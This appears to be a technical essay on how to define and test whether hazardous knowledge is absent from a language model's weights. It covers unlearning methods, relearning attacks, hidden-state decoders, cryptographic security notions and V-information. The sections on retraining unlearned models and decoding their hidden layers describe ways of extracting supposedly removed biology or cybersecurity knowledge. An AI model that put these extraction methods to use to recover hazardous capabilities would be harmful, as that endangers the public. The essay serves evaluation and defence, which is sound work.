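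Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make those changes easier for unlearning to reverse. They therefore warn that tests on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from original training. The low rate also doesn't prove that the birthdays are gone. As they note, a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model could defeat the attack without removing anything.

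### What later tests found

These results date from 2024, and researchers have since designed unlearning methods to withstand this attack. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, propose KUnBR, which looks for the layers with most of the unwanted knowledge and puts them back into the original model for separate unlearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combine several techniques. Both papers compare their methods with RMU on Llama models with 8 billion weights:

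| Facts and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, RMU | 63.2% | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| Years, KUnBR | 63.2% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity, best combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU still fails, but the newer methods hold up much better. Xiao and colleagues' best combination barely affected general knowledge. Before retraining, KUnBR looked slightly worse than RMU on Years, so a test without retraining would have wrongly ranked RMU above KUnBR.

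We can translate the scores on Years into bits by treating each question as a random draw with four equally likely answers. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 68.3 percent implies that a model carries at least 0.60 of the 2 bits per question, and 36.0 percent implies at least 0.04. These are lower bounds, so the KUnBR model could still carry both bits about every question.

Guo and colleagues also report that accuracy on the invented birthdays rose from 23.5 to 87.2 percent after gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the training on other text. This result is hard to reconcile with Deeb and Roger's correction. The two teams may have used different versions of the dataset or tuned the methods differently. Until someone resolves the conflict, the evidence that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove is weak.

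Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the fragility of older methods. A model's internal states vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the states along the high-variance directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 percent of this change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change that an attacker reverses along a direction with variance σ²:

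share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. By this formula, a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Xiao and colleagues therefore concentrate unlearning on the low-variance directions. They also argue that even unlimited retraining can't reliably restore these, because the training signals along them average out. But the formula itself describes a delay, so a good result after a fixed number of steps may partly reflect when the attacker stopped.

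*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports another method that resists retraining. The researchers made a model unlearn five topics, then retrained it on two of them and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The paper concludes that the attack recovers little, which is a fair reading of 9 out of 60, but the count was still rising slowly when the test ended.

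Even a large recovery can be hard to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the unlearning methods that looked best before retraining tended to allow the most recovery afterwards. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, retraining after RMU raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by 28 percentage points from near chance. After gradient ascent, the gain was 17 points, but gradient ascent had severely damaged the whole model, and retraining also raised general accuracy from 26 to 55 percent. The paper concludes that retraining had partly repaired a broken model rather than restored the target knowledge. This distinction doesn't matter for the zero-information definition, because if the retraining data didn't supply the answers, the information must have been in the weights.

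### Reading answers from the hidden layers

An auditor can also examine the model's hidden states instead of its weights. These are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes a prompt. Reisizadeh and colleagues present a theorem and an experiment on how much hidden states reveal beyond the model's outputs.

In the theorem, S is the sensitive content of an answer, R is the hidden state before the last layer, Z is the next word and C is the text so far. The sensitive content moves the hidden state along some direction by an average amount μ, which depends on S, and Gaussian noise with variance τ² blurs the movement. A move of one unit along this direction changes the scores of all possible next words by the same amount, give or take at most ε. In nats, the theorem says

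I(S;R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ).

The entropy power N(μ) measures how widely μ spreads. If μ follows a bell curve, it equals the variance of μ. When that variance is 15 times that of the noise, the hidden state carries at least 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, of information. If ε is zero, the output carries no information.

The first inequality holds because an observer can read the position along the direction. This position is μ plus noise, and the entropy power of the sum is at least N(μ) + τ². The second inequality comes from comparing two possible contents whose average positions differ by d. After the common shift cancels, their scores differ by at most εd, so the divergence between the resulting word probabilities is at most ½ε²d². Averaging over pairs of contents gives the bound.

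The lower bound is zero for a fact with a fixed list of answers, even if the hidden state reveals the answer. If the answer is either 1948 or 1949, μ takes only two values, so its entropy power is zero and so is the bound. But if those two values are four standard deviations of noise apart, an observer who picks the one nearer the hidden state is right 97.7 percent of the time, so the state carries at least 0.84 bits about the year.

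The noise is a more serious problem. The theorem requires it to be independent of the text so far, but Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a network in which that text completely determines the hidden state, leaving no independent noise. The text then also determines the probabilities of the next word, so I(S;Z|C) is zero for every model, including one that always gives the right answer. The theorem therefore describes an idealised noisy network. The basic point still holds, because equal shifts cancel even without the noise.

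The experiment with decoders provides better evidence. The researchers trained one decoder per layer on 80 percent of the questions the models were meant to forget, then tested it on the rest. The three benchmarks covered 20 fictitious authors, BBC news articles and hazardous biology. With almost all the methods they tested, more information leaked through the hidden layers than through the output. On the news articles, the models reproduced almost nothing word for word, but the decoders still recovered a good deal of information.

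The ranking of methods depended on the decoder. On multiple-choice biology questions, where a lower score means better forgetting, RMU scored 31.2 percent and two other methods scored 41.6 and 42.5 percent. Earlier researchers also found little information in RMU's hidden layers using simple linear decoders. But the decoders that write free text recovered substantially more from RMU than from the other two methods.

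A decoder trained on some facts about an author might guess others, so the test questions may not be fully independent of the training questions. Repeating the test on a model that had never learned the answers would show how much of the score comes from such guessing.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method of their own, PARS, which trains a model against these decoders. They tested it on the news articles by retraining each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material. The scores measure how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the real text:

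| Method | After unlearning | After 75 steps of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.3 | not tested |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS does best, though its score of 26.8 is 35 percent below SAM's, not 61 percent as the paper claims. SimNPO's score after retraining is higher than the original model's, so the model probably relearned some of the text during retraining. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the data into independent facts.

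### The dispute over probes

Researchers studying what grammatical information language models contain had already run into the difficulty of measuring information with decoders, which they call probes. A probe might predict a word's part of speech from the model's internal representation of it. Many researchers preferred simple probes, because a powerful one might learn grammar on its own instead of finding it in the representation. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each word a random label, testing how well the same probe learns these labels, and preferring probes that do much better on real grammar.

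Pimentel and colleagues objected that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should always use the best probe they can build, since a better probe gives a tighter lower bound. They also assumed that no two words in context ever get exactly the same representation, which is plausible because the representations are long lists of real numbers. Under that assumption, the sentence can be recovered from its representations, so by the data-processing inequality the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

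A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of the model. It would give the same result for a well-trained network and one with random weights, as long as both give different sentences different representations.

Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT, a language model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed representation. BERT's representation determines the word, so it can't contain less information than fastText's. Yet on parts of speech, the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. With the available data, the probes couldn't extract all the information in BERT's representations.

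Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but they left open how to define ease of extraction. They said no one had tried to define it before, except possibly Xu and colleagues in their theory of usable information.

Their argument also applies to weights. There are far more possible corpora than sets of weights, so some corpora must produce the same weights, but two that differ in only one sentence rarely would. For the observer who knows the seed and the rest of the data, a perfect measurement would mostly show whether the training data depended on F, which she could have learned from the data.

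The tests that researchers can run all use extractors of limited power, even when the stated goal is stricter. Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information, but their attacker has 628 questions and six rounds of training. Xiao and colleagues say that the mutual information should approach zero, but use the same kind of attack. Reisizadeh and colleagues want sensitive content to be unrecoverable from the hidden states, and check this with one decoder per layer, trained for at most 50 rounds. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best possible probe, but train 50 small networks for each estimate and keep the best one. An auditor can use a stronger extractor than any of these, but its power will still be limited because it has to finish running.

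## How does limiting the adversary's computation change the definition?

Real extractors have limited computing power, so a definition could count a fact as absent from a model if nobody with a stated amount of computing power could extract it, even if an observer with unlimited power could. Cryptographers limited the adversary in the same way decades ago, because defending against an unlimited one was impractical.

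### From perfect secrecy to semantic security

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon asked how secure a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting an encrypted message doesn't change the probabilities an enemy assigns to the possible messages. This is the zero-information definition, with the message in place of F and the encrypted message in place of W.

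Perfect secrecy is possible. Suppose the message is either yes or no, and the sender and recipient have secretly agreed on one of two equally likely keys. The first key turns yes into 0 and no into 1, and the second does the opposite. An enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about the message, because a 0 is equally likely whether the message is yes or no.

Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Every possible message must be able to produce the encrypted message that the enemy sees, or she could rule some messages out. A single key can't turn two different messages into the same encrypted message, because the recipient couldn't tell them apart. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. To hide a million bits, for example, the sender and recipient must first share a million bits of key.

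With shorter keys, the encrypted message usually determines the original. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English are enough to solve a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. But the enemy still has to find the solution, and Shannon noted that two ciphers with keys of the same size can differ greatly in how much work this takes. He called the study of this work "practical secrecy".

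*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defines security by what an efficient adversary can do. It compares two guessing games. In the first, the adversary guesses some feature of a message, such as its first letter, without seeing anything, so her best strategy is to name the most likely answer. In the second, she chooses the feature herself and sees the encrypted message. The system is semantically secure if no efficient adversary has a noticeably better chance of guessing correctly in the second game than in the first. An adversary is efficient if her resources grow no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and an advantage is noticeable if it shrinks no faster than one divided by such a power.

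Their encryption method shows what limiting the adversary's computation makes possible. The recipient publishes a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a suitable number y. To send a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends the remainder when x² is divided by n. To send a 1, she uses y × x² instead of x². For example, if n = 21 and y = 5, she could encrypt 0 as 4² = 16 and 1 as 5 × 2² = 20. The recipient knows that 3 is a factor of 21, so he divides the number he receives by 3. The remainder is 1 for an encrypted 0 and 2 for an encrypted 1. Anyone can factor 21, but if n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 without knowing n's factors.

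Goldwasser and Micali gave up protection against an adversary with unlimited computing power, who could factor n and read every message. They also gave up an unconditional proof, because theirs assumes that the underlying problem in number theory is hard, which nobody has proved. In return, the recipient can publish one short key and receive any number of encrypted messages from people he has never met.

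An encrypted message only has to be useful to someone with the secret key, whereas a model has to be useful to people who have no secret, any of whom may be the adversary. A cryptographer can also lengthen the key until the adversary's advantage is as small as she likes, but a developer has one model of a given size. Her definition therefore needs actual numbers for the adversary's resources and advantage.

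### A bounded definition

The following definition adapts semantic security to a target fact. It is a synthesis, and no single source states it in this form. F is absent from the model, for budget t, side information z and margin δ, if every extractor A within the budget satisfies

Pr[A(W, z) = F] ≤ max Pr[B(z) = F] + δ,

where the maximum runs over all procedures B within the same budget. In words, having the model raises the best achievable chance of outputting F by at most δ.

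The bounded definition covers only extractors that fit the computation budget, but it covers all of those, including methods that nobody has invented yet. As with the zero-information definition, the developer therefore doesn't have to list the attacks.

The budget t limits computing time, data and queries. If the developer keeps the weights private, A receives access to the model instead of W, and the number of queries matters more. The side information z is whatever the adversary already has, such as textbooks or the product of two primes. It appears on both sides so that her prior knowledge isn't counted as information from the model. The first term on the right is the baseline, her chance of success without the model. A margin δ of 0.01 lets the model raise that chance by at most one percentage point.

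The probabilities are over the possible answers, the chance events in training and any random choices the extractor makes. An analyst therefore still has to specify how the world might have been.

The definition also counts only successful guesses at F itself, so it misses information that doesn't change the adversary's best guess. It is therefore weaker than zero information, even with an unlimited budget and δ = 0. Goldwasser and Micali avoid this problem by requiring security for every feature of the message and every probability distribution over messages. A developer could require the same for F, but she would have much more to show. She could also count partial success, such as F appearing among the extractor's first ten answers.

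### Without a model, or with a different one?

The definition's baseline is an adversary B without a model. A developer could instead give B the weights R of a reference model, such as one trained without the hazardous documents. The baseline then becomes max Pr[B(R, z) = F].

Suppose an adversary with a month to work has a 5 percent chance of finding F on her own, 30 percent with the reference model and 32 percent with the model under test. The model under test adds 27 percentage points compared with no model and 2 compared with the reference model. Most of the 27 points come from general abilities that both models share, such as explaining textbooks and writing code.

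The baseline without a model is the right one for a developer who wants to know whether releasing her model would help the adversary. But a model that reasons well will often fail this test for a fact that people can deduce, even if it never saw a hazardous document. The reference model is the right baseline for measuring what the hazardous documents added, or whether unlearning removed it, but this comparison can make a dangerous model look safe. If the adversary succeeds 90 percent of the time with the reference model and 91 percent with the model under test, the documents added little, but F can be extracted from both models.

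*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) also adapts semantic security to unlearning and uses a retrained model as its reference, but its test is whether an adversary can tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

The first baseline also depends on what z includes. If the adversary can download other capable models, they belong in her side information, and the baseline rises. A model with unchanged weights could therefore fail the definition one year and pass it the next because someone else released a similar model. This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but any claim that the fact is absent from a model then has to include a date.

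### A search with and without a hint

Suppose F is the setting of a lock with 40 switches, each either up or down. There are 2⁴⁰ equally likely settings, a little over a trillion. The adversary knows a setting is right when the lock opens, and she can make at most 2³⁰ attempts, about a billion. Without a model, her chance of success is 2³⁰/2⁴⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose a model's weights reveal the positions of 12 switches. This leaves 2²⁸ settings, about 270 million. The bounded searcher can try them all, so she is certain to open the lock. An unbounded searcher can try all 2⁴⁰ settings, so she opens it with or without the model.

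| Attempts the adversary can afford | Chance without the model | Chance with the hint | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 2²⁸ | 0.02% | 100% | 99.98 |
| 2³⁰ | 0.1% | 100% | 99.9 |
| 2³⁸ | 25% | 100% | 75 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With a margin of one percentage point, the setting counts as absent from the model for an adversary with 2²⁰ attempts and for one with 2⁴⁰, but not for those in between. The first adversary has too few attempts to use the hint, and the second has so many that it doesn't need it. A developer therefore can't assume that a claim for a large budget also covers smaller ones. If she doesn't know how many attempts her adversaries can make, she has to check a range of budgets.

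Mutual information misses this pattern because it doesn't depend on how many combinations an observer can try. The weights carry 12 bits about the setting for an observer without the lock, but none for one who has it, because the lock determines the setting and she could find it by trying every combination.

The bounded definition also gives sensible answers when people can deduce F from harmless facts. For example, factoring the number RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years. Before anyone had done it, an adversary with the number and a day on a laptop would have had practically no chance of finding the factors, as far as anyone knows. A model that stored only the number wouldn't have improved her chance, so the factors would count as absent from it. They would count as present in a model that stored them, because she would then be certain to succeed. Mutual information couldn't distinguish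 these two models under any choice of side information.

If the adversary could use several thousand core-years of computation, she could find the factors herself and neither model would add anything. The same is true of 8051 for an adversary with a calculator. But if the adversary with thousands of core-years did not already know the 250-digit product, the model that stores it would make a large difference, because it would give her the number to factor.

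### The program that simply prints the answer

The example was set at a time when nobody knew the factors of RSA-250, but this makes no difference under the definition, because the baseline is the best possible procedure, whether or not anyone knows it. One possible procedure is a short program that prints the two factors, which existed in the mathematical sense before anyone could have written it. With that program, the adversary always succeeds without a model. No model can improve on this, so every model passes.

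The same problem arises for any single fact. A program that prints "1948" gives the founding year of the WHO at almost no cost.

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn a string of any length into a short string of fixed length. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so some different inputs must have the same output. Such a pair is called a collision, and nobody can find one for a good hash function. But Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that there is always a short, fast program that prints a collision, though people may not know which program it is. He attributes a hash function's security to "humanity's inability to find a collision, not the computational complexity of printing one".

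The traditional solution is to define security for a family of hash functions and choose one at random. The adversary must use the same program whichever function is chosen, so building one collision into it is not enough. For facts, this means treating the answer as drawn from a distribution. If the WHO was equally likely to have been founded in 1948 or 1949, a program that always prints "1948" is right only half the time, and a model that reveals the year does better.

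Rogaway dislikes this solution for real hash functions. SHA-1, a widely used one, came from the US standards agency NIST, which never said it picked the function at random from a family. A definition based on random choice therefore describes something that apparently didn't happen. The same objection applies to the founding of the WHO, but not to invented facts that a researcher picks at random.

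Another solution is to restrict the definition to extractors that someone can actually construct. Rogaway considers it hopeless to build a mathematical theory on what humankind currently knows, so he suggests proving theorems that contain explicit algorithms. One of his examples is a signature scheme that signs the hash of a message rather than the message itself. The usual theorem would be that if an effective attack on the scheme exists, then an effective attack on one of its components exists. This is trivially true for the hash function. Rogaway's version gives algorithms that turn any attack on the scheme into an attack on a component, so anyone who can break the scheme also knows how to forge the underlying signatures or find a collision in the hash function.

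A similar recipe exists for some models. Suppose a developer trains a model only on public text and publishes the training procedure. An adversary who has an extractor for F can train her own copy and run the extractor on that. On average, the extractor works as well on her copy as on the released model. The released model can therefore save her no more than the computation needed to train a copy. This argument holds for any fact and needs no distribution over answers. But training a large model may take far more computation than she could ever obtain, so the released model may give her access to F that she would otherwise lack.

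A developer can also test what extractors people are able to build by giving one team the model and a budget, and giving an equally skilled team the same budget without the model. She tells neither team the answer, which rules out a program that just prints it, as long as nobody on either team already knows it. If the team with the model does no better, that is evidence that the model meets the bounded definition, but it doesn't prove that every extractor fails, because the teams tried only the methods they thought of.

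### V-information

A chance of success is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how much closer to the answer the model has brought someone who still guesses wrong. Xu and colleagues propose a measure in bits that also limits the observer. They specify a set V of prediction rules that the observer may use. Each rule f takes the weights, or nothing at all, and assigns a probability to every possible answer. With f[W](F) for the probability that a rule assigns to the true answer, the remaining uncertainty is

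H_V(F|W) = inf E[−log₂ f[W](F)],

where "inf" means the lowest average that the rules in V can reach or approach. H_V(F) is the same quantity for rules that don't see the weights. V-information is the difference:

I_V(W → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F|W).

If V contains every possible rule, V-information is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the weights, which ensures that V-information is never negative. It is zero whenever W and F are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent, because the weights may contain information that no rule in V can use.

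Computation can increase V-information. Suppose two of the weights are random bits, and F is yes if they differ and no if they are the same. Let V contain only linear rules, which add up the weights with fixed multipliers and turn the total into a probability. No such rule can predict F better than a fifty-fifty guess, so the V-information is zero. If the two bits are then compared and the result is stored as a third weight, a linear rule can read F from that weight, and V-information rises to 1 bit. Mutual information stays at 1 bit throughout.

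The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for V-information, and an attacker may be able to increase a model's V-information by training it further on unrelated text. But a version of the inequality survives if the analyst keeps track of the cost. Let I_t be the V-information for all rules that run within time t, and let g be some processing of the weights that takes time s. Then

I_t(g(W) → F) ≤ I_{t+s}(W → F),

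because an observer with time t + s can do the processing herself and then apply the rule. (This assumes that even the quickest rules can state any fixed set of probabilities for the answers.) A developer who makes a claim for budget t should therefore include the time an attacker might spend preparing the model.

V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Xu and colleagues mention one-way functions, such as multiplying two large primes, which are easy to compute but seemingly hard to reverse. For an observer with limited time, the factors carry full information about the product, but the product may carry very little usable information about the factors.

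The main practical advantage is that researchers can estimate V-information from samples. They look for the rule in V that predicts best on N pairs of weights and facts, and do the same without the weights. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2η, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/η)/N).

R measures how easily the rules in V can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. B limits how large the rules' log probabilities can be in absolute value. The error is in nats. Unlike the cautious estimates of mutual information discussed earlier, this gives an upper bound as well as a lower one. An auditor can therefore show that no rule in V gets more than a certain amount of information from the weights.

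The guarantee is weak for small samples. Suppose the rules never assign any answer a probability below 1 percent, and an auditor wants 95 percent confidence. The second term alone is then about 1.1 bits with 1,000 pairs, which is more than a yes-or-no fact contains, and about 0.11 bits with 100,000 pairs. The true error may be much smaller, but the auditor needs many pairs of weights and facts to guarantee that, and a single model of the real world provides only one pair.

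### Does the rule have to produce the answer?

V-information can be misleading when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Consider a rule that assigns probability 1 to a setting if it opens the lock and 0 otherwise. Someone who has the lock can work out this probability for any proposed setting with one attempt, and the rule predicts the correct setting perfectly. If V includes the rule, no uncertainty remains and no model can add any V-information, even though the person with the lock may not know how to open it.

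The definition in Finzi and colleagues avoids this by requiring a program, within the time limit, both to calculate the probability of any proposed answer and to produce random answers with those probabilities. The rule for the lock can't produce the right setting without a search. With 2³⁰ attempts, an adversary has only a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of finding it, so about 10 bits of uncertainty remain.

The table compares four models for an adversary limited to 2³⁰ attempts. V contains every rule that can produce answers within that limit. In the third row, the developer has encrypted the hint by Goldwasser and Micali's method and stored it alongside the public key. Breaking the encryption would take more than 2³⁰ attempts.

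| What the weights hold | Mutual information, without the lock | Mutual information, with the lock | Chance of opening the lock | V-information, with the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the setting | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.1% | 0 bits |
| The positions of 12 switches | 12 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 10 bits |
| The same 12 positions, encrypted | 12 bits | 0 bits | 0.1% | 0 bits |
| The whole setting | 40 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 10 bits |

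Only the last two columns reflect what the adversary can do. They don't distinguish 12 positions from the whole setting, because she opens the lock in both cases. They would if she had fewer attempts.

### Adding to a reference model instead of subtracting it

V-information can also use a reference model as the baseline. The simplest way is to subtract the V-information in the reference model from the V-information in the model under test. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. A representation might encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words have an obvious part of speech, so a probe given this representation does worse than one given only the word. Subtraction then gives a negative number, although the representation contains information that the word lacks.

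Hewitt and colleagues instead give one probe the baseline and the other probe both the baseline and the representation. In the notation used here, with R now standing for the reference model's weights, they measure

I_V(W → F | R) = H_V(F|R) − H_V(F|R, W).

Suppose F consists of two independent yes-or-no answers. The reference model reveals only the first, and the model under test reveals only the second. Each carries 1 bit about F, so subtraction gives zero, as if the model under test added nothing. The conditional measure gives 1 bit. If the reference model is public, the conditional measure is the right one, because an adversary can use both models and learn all of F.

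The difference also affected the results when Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on ELMo, an early language model with one layer for individual words and two further layers that take account of context. For broad parts of speech, subtracting the word layer's score left 0.20 bits in the first context layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the two context layers was therefore information already available from the word.

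The conditional measure also avoids a dilemma that mutual information creates for hazardous facts. When harmless facts E imply F, I(W;F|E) is zero for every model, but I_V(W → F | E) is zero only if the weights add nothing the observer can use to predict F. If she can't deduce F from E within her computing budget, a model whose weights contain F in a form she can use scores above zero.

### Time-bounded entropy

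V-information needs a distribution over weights. Finzi and colleagues' measure can instead take one finished model as it is. Their starting point is a random variable X, such as a large set of facts, and all the programs P that can handle it within time T. Among these, they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits it then takes to specify X. The time-bounded entropy is the second term for the chosen program:

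H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

It is the part of X that remains unpredictable to an observer with time T. The length of P*, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, measures how much structure that observer can find.

They also define H_T(X|w), for which the program may read a fixed string w, and they mention a trained model as an example of such a string. A developer could therefore calculate

H_T(X) − H_T(X|w)

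to see how much a particular model's weights reduce the unpredictability of a set of facts. She would still need a distribution over the facts, but not one over training runs.

This difference can be larger than the mutual information. Finzi and colleagues consider pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random. They prove that the string has almost as many bits of time-bounded entropy as its length, for an observer whose time is limited to some power of the seed's length. Suppose X is a million-bit string generated from a 128-bit seed, and a model's weights contain the seed. X has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy, so the weights can't carry more than 128 bits about it. But for the limited observer, the weights reduce the unpredictability of X from about a million bits to almost nothing.

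Including the program's length helps with fixed facts. If X is a fixed list of 10,000 unrelated dates, a program that prints the list must contain all of them, so it is at least about as long as the list. If the developer adds this length to the remaining entropy, the total is no longer near zero for a program that prints the list.

For a single short fact, however, the measure may not show that a model knows it. A date that is equally likely to fall in any of 1,024 years takes 10 bits to specify. A program that runs a model, asks it for the date and reads the reply might take 20,000 bits. The shortest description of the date therefore does not use the model, even if the model would give the date when asked. Specifying 10,000 such dates takes 100,000 bits, so the same 20,000-bit program would shorten the description. The measure is therefore better suited to a whole hazardous subject than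 to a single fact.

Finzi and colleagues can't search through all possible programs, so they train neural networks and use the best description they find. An auditor using this method might overlook a short, fast program that reads the facts from the weights. She would then overestimate how unpredictable the facts remain, and so underestimate what the model reveals.

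## What can a bounded claim of absence promise, and what can it not?

Limiting the adversary's computation doesn't guarantee that anyone can meet the resulting definition. Brimhall and colleagues adapt semantic security into a definition they call "computational unlearning", which considers only efficient adversaries, and prove that several common kinds of unlearning can never meet it.

### A bounded standard that methods still fail

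The standard takes the form of a game between a developer and an adversary:

1. The adversary chooses the training data. The developer trains a model on them and hands it over.
2. The adversary picks the training examples that the developer must delete.
3. The developer applies the unlearning method to the original model, and also trains a control model from scratch without the deleted examples.
4. The developer presents the two models in random order, and the adversary guesses which is which.

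An unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary can be right noticeably more than half the time. The adversary knows how the developer trains and unlearns. In the stricter version of the game, she also sees both models' weights, and in the weaker version she can only query the models.

Some learning algorithms make this easy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new image by finding the most similar ones. Deleting an example from the store leaves exactly the model that retraining without it would have produced.

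Neural networks are harder because training them involves chance. Suppose the unlearning method is deterministic, so it always turns the same model into the same result. The adversary has the original model, so she runs the method herself and checks which of the two models matches her result. She has to guess only if the control happens to have exactly the same weights. If that happens with probability p, she wins with probability 1 − p/2. For a neural network p is practically zero, so no deterministic method can pass.

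If training is deterministic, a tester can retrain the control model and compare against it, so an unlearning method passes only if it reproduces that model exactly.

Brimhall and colleagues conclude that several published methods can never pass, including some with formal deletion guarantees. However, one of those has a noise setting, and the proof covers it only if the noise is added during training, not unlearning.

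Randomness can help a method pass, but it can also make the model useless. *Differential privacy* adds noise so that no single training example has much effect on the probability of any result. Suppose a developer adds such noise to a model's answers and then ignores deletion requests. This passes the weaker version of the game if the noise makes each example's influence negligible. But the adversary can ask the developer to delete all the training data, which makes the control an untrained network. The model's answers must then be practically indistinguishable from that network's, so the model is useless.

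To see how strong the noise must be, suppose that deleting one example can change the log probability of an answer by at most ε. Deleting a million examples could then change it by up to a million times ε, so keeping the total change below 0.01 requires an ε below one hundred-millionth. This result concerns noise in the answers, and Brimhall and colleagues point out that adding noise during training may not have the same effect. They also allow the adversary a very large number of queries, whereas most practical uses of differential privacy limit the number.

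The researchers then played the game with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on 50,000 small images in ten classes. They tested four unlearning methods and ran 128 trials for each setting. The adversary compared simple statistics of the models' answers. She was right more than 60 percent of the time however many images the developer deleted, and every time when he deleted a whole class. She could identify the unlearned models because their answers were closer to the original model's than the control's were. Most methods also overcorrected, making the deleted images look less like training data to the unlearned model than to a model that had never seen them.

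An unlearning method may also lack the information it needs to match a retrained model, however much computation it can use. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, consider methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. In one of their cases, the learner stores the smallest positive example it has seen. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 9. The learner stores 3 for both. If someone asks for the example at 3 to be deleted, retraining would give 4 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but the unlearning method can't get both right because it receives the same input in both cases.

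A model can avoid this problem by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues prove that, for simple learners of this kind, the information a model must store grows at least in proportion to the number of deletions it has to support. A developer who still has the rest of the training data doesn't face this obstacle.

### Passing the game and lacking a fact

These impossibility results don't rule out the bounded definition of absence for a fact F, because their game tests only whether an adversary can detect that unlearning took place. She starts with the original model, so she may already know every hazardous fact in it. A developer who removed F completely but left an odd pattern in a single weight would lose the game.

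Passing the game would nevertheless be valuable. Suppose an efficient extractor outputs F with probability a from the unlearned model and b from the control. An adversary who knows F can run the extractor on both models. If only one of them yields F, she names that one as the unlearned model, and otherwise she tosses a coin. She is right with probability

½ + (a − b)/2.

For example, if a is 32 percent and b is 30 percent, she wins 51 percent of the time. To pass, a method must therefore keep a at most negligibly larger than b for every efficient extractor. It then satisfies the bounded definition with the retrained model as the baseline, but the retrained model may also reveal F.

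### Ciphers have keys and hard problems

A developer's model might meet the bounded definition for a fact, but she has no way to prove that it does.

A cipher's security also rests on an unproved assumption, but researchers have at least tried for decades to solve the underlying problem quickly and failed.

Nobody has linked extracting facts from a trained model to a problem of this kind, so a method for reading F from the weights with little computation would not contradict any established conjecture in mathematics. The model's users also have no secret key that distinguishes them from the adversary.

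A hard problem can sometimes support part of a claim of absence. For example, a developer whose model stored the product RSA-250 could once have cited the difficulty of factoring it. She would still have had to show that the factors weren't stored elsewhere in the weights.

A provider can lock hazardous knowledge behind a cryptographic key if the knowledge is kept outside the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a provider could train a model without such knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it. Ordinary cryptography can protect the database because other users never need it. This works only if the model lacks the knowledge, which the provider still has to establish.

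### Extractors that nobody tried

Without a proof, the developer has to rely on tests, which cover only the extractors that somebody ran. About 10³⁰¹ different programs are 1,000 bits long, and a good extractor may be much longer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what the worst-case attack could achieve, and they think other attacks would probably do better.

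More testing helps less than one might expect. Researchers tend to try methods that have worked before, so a hundred failed attempts to extract the fact may all have failed for the same reason. An adversary needs only one method that works, and can use one the auditor didn't try.

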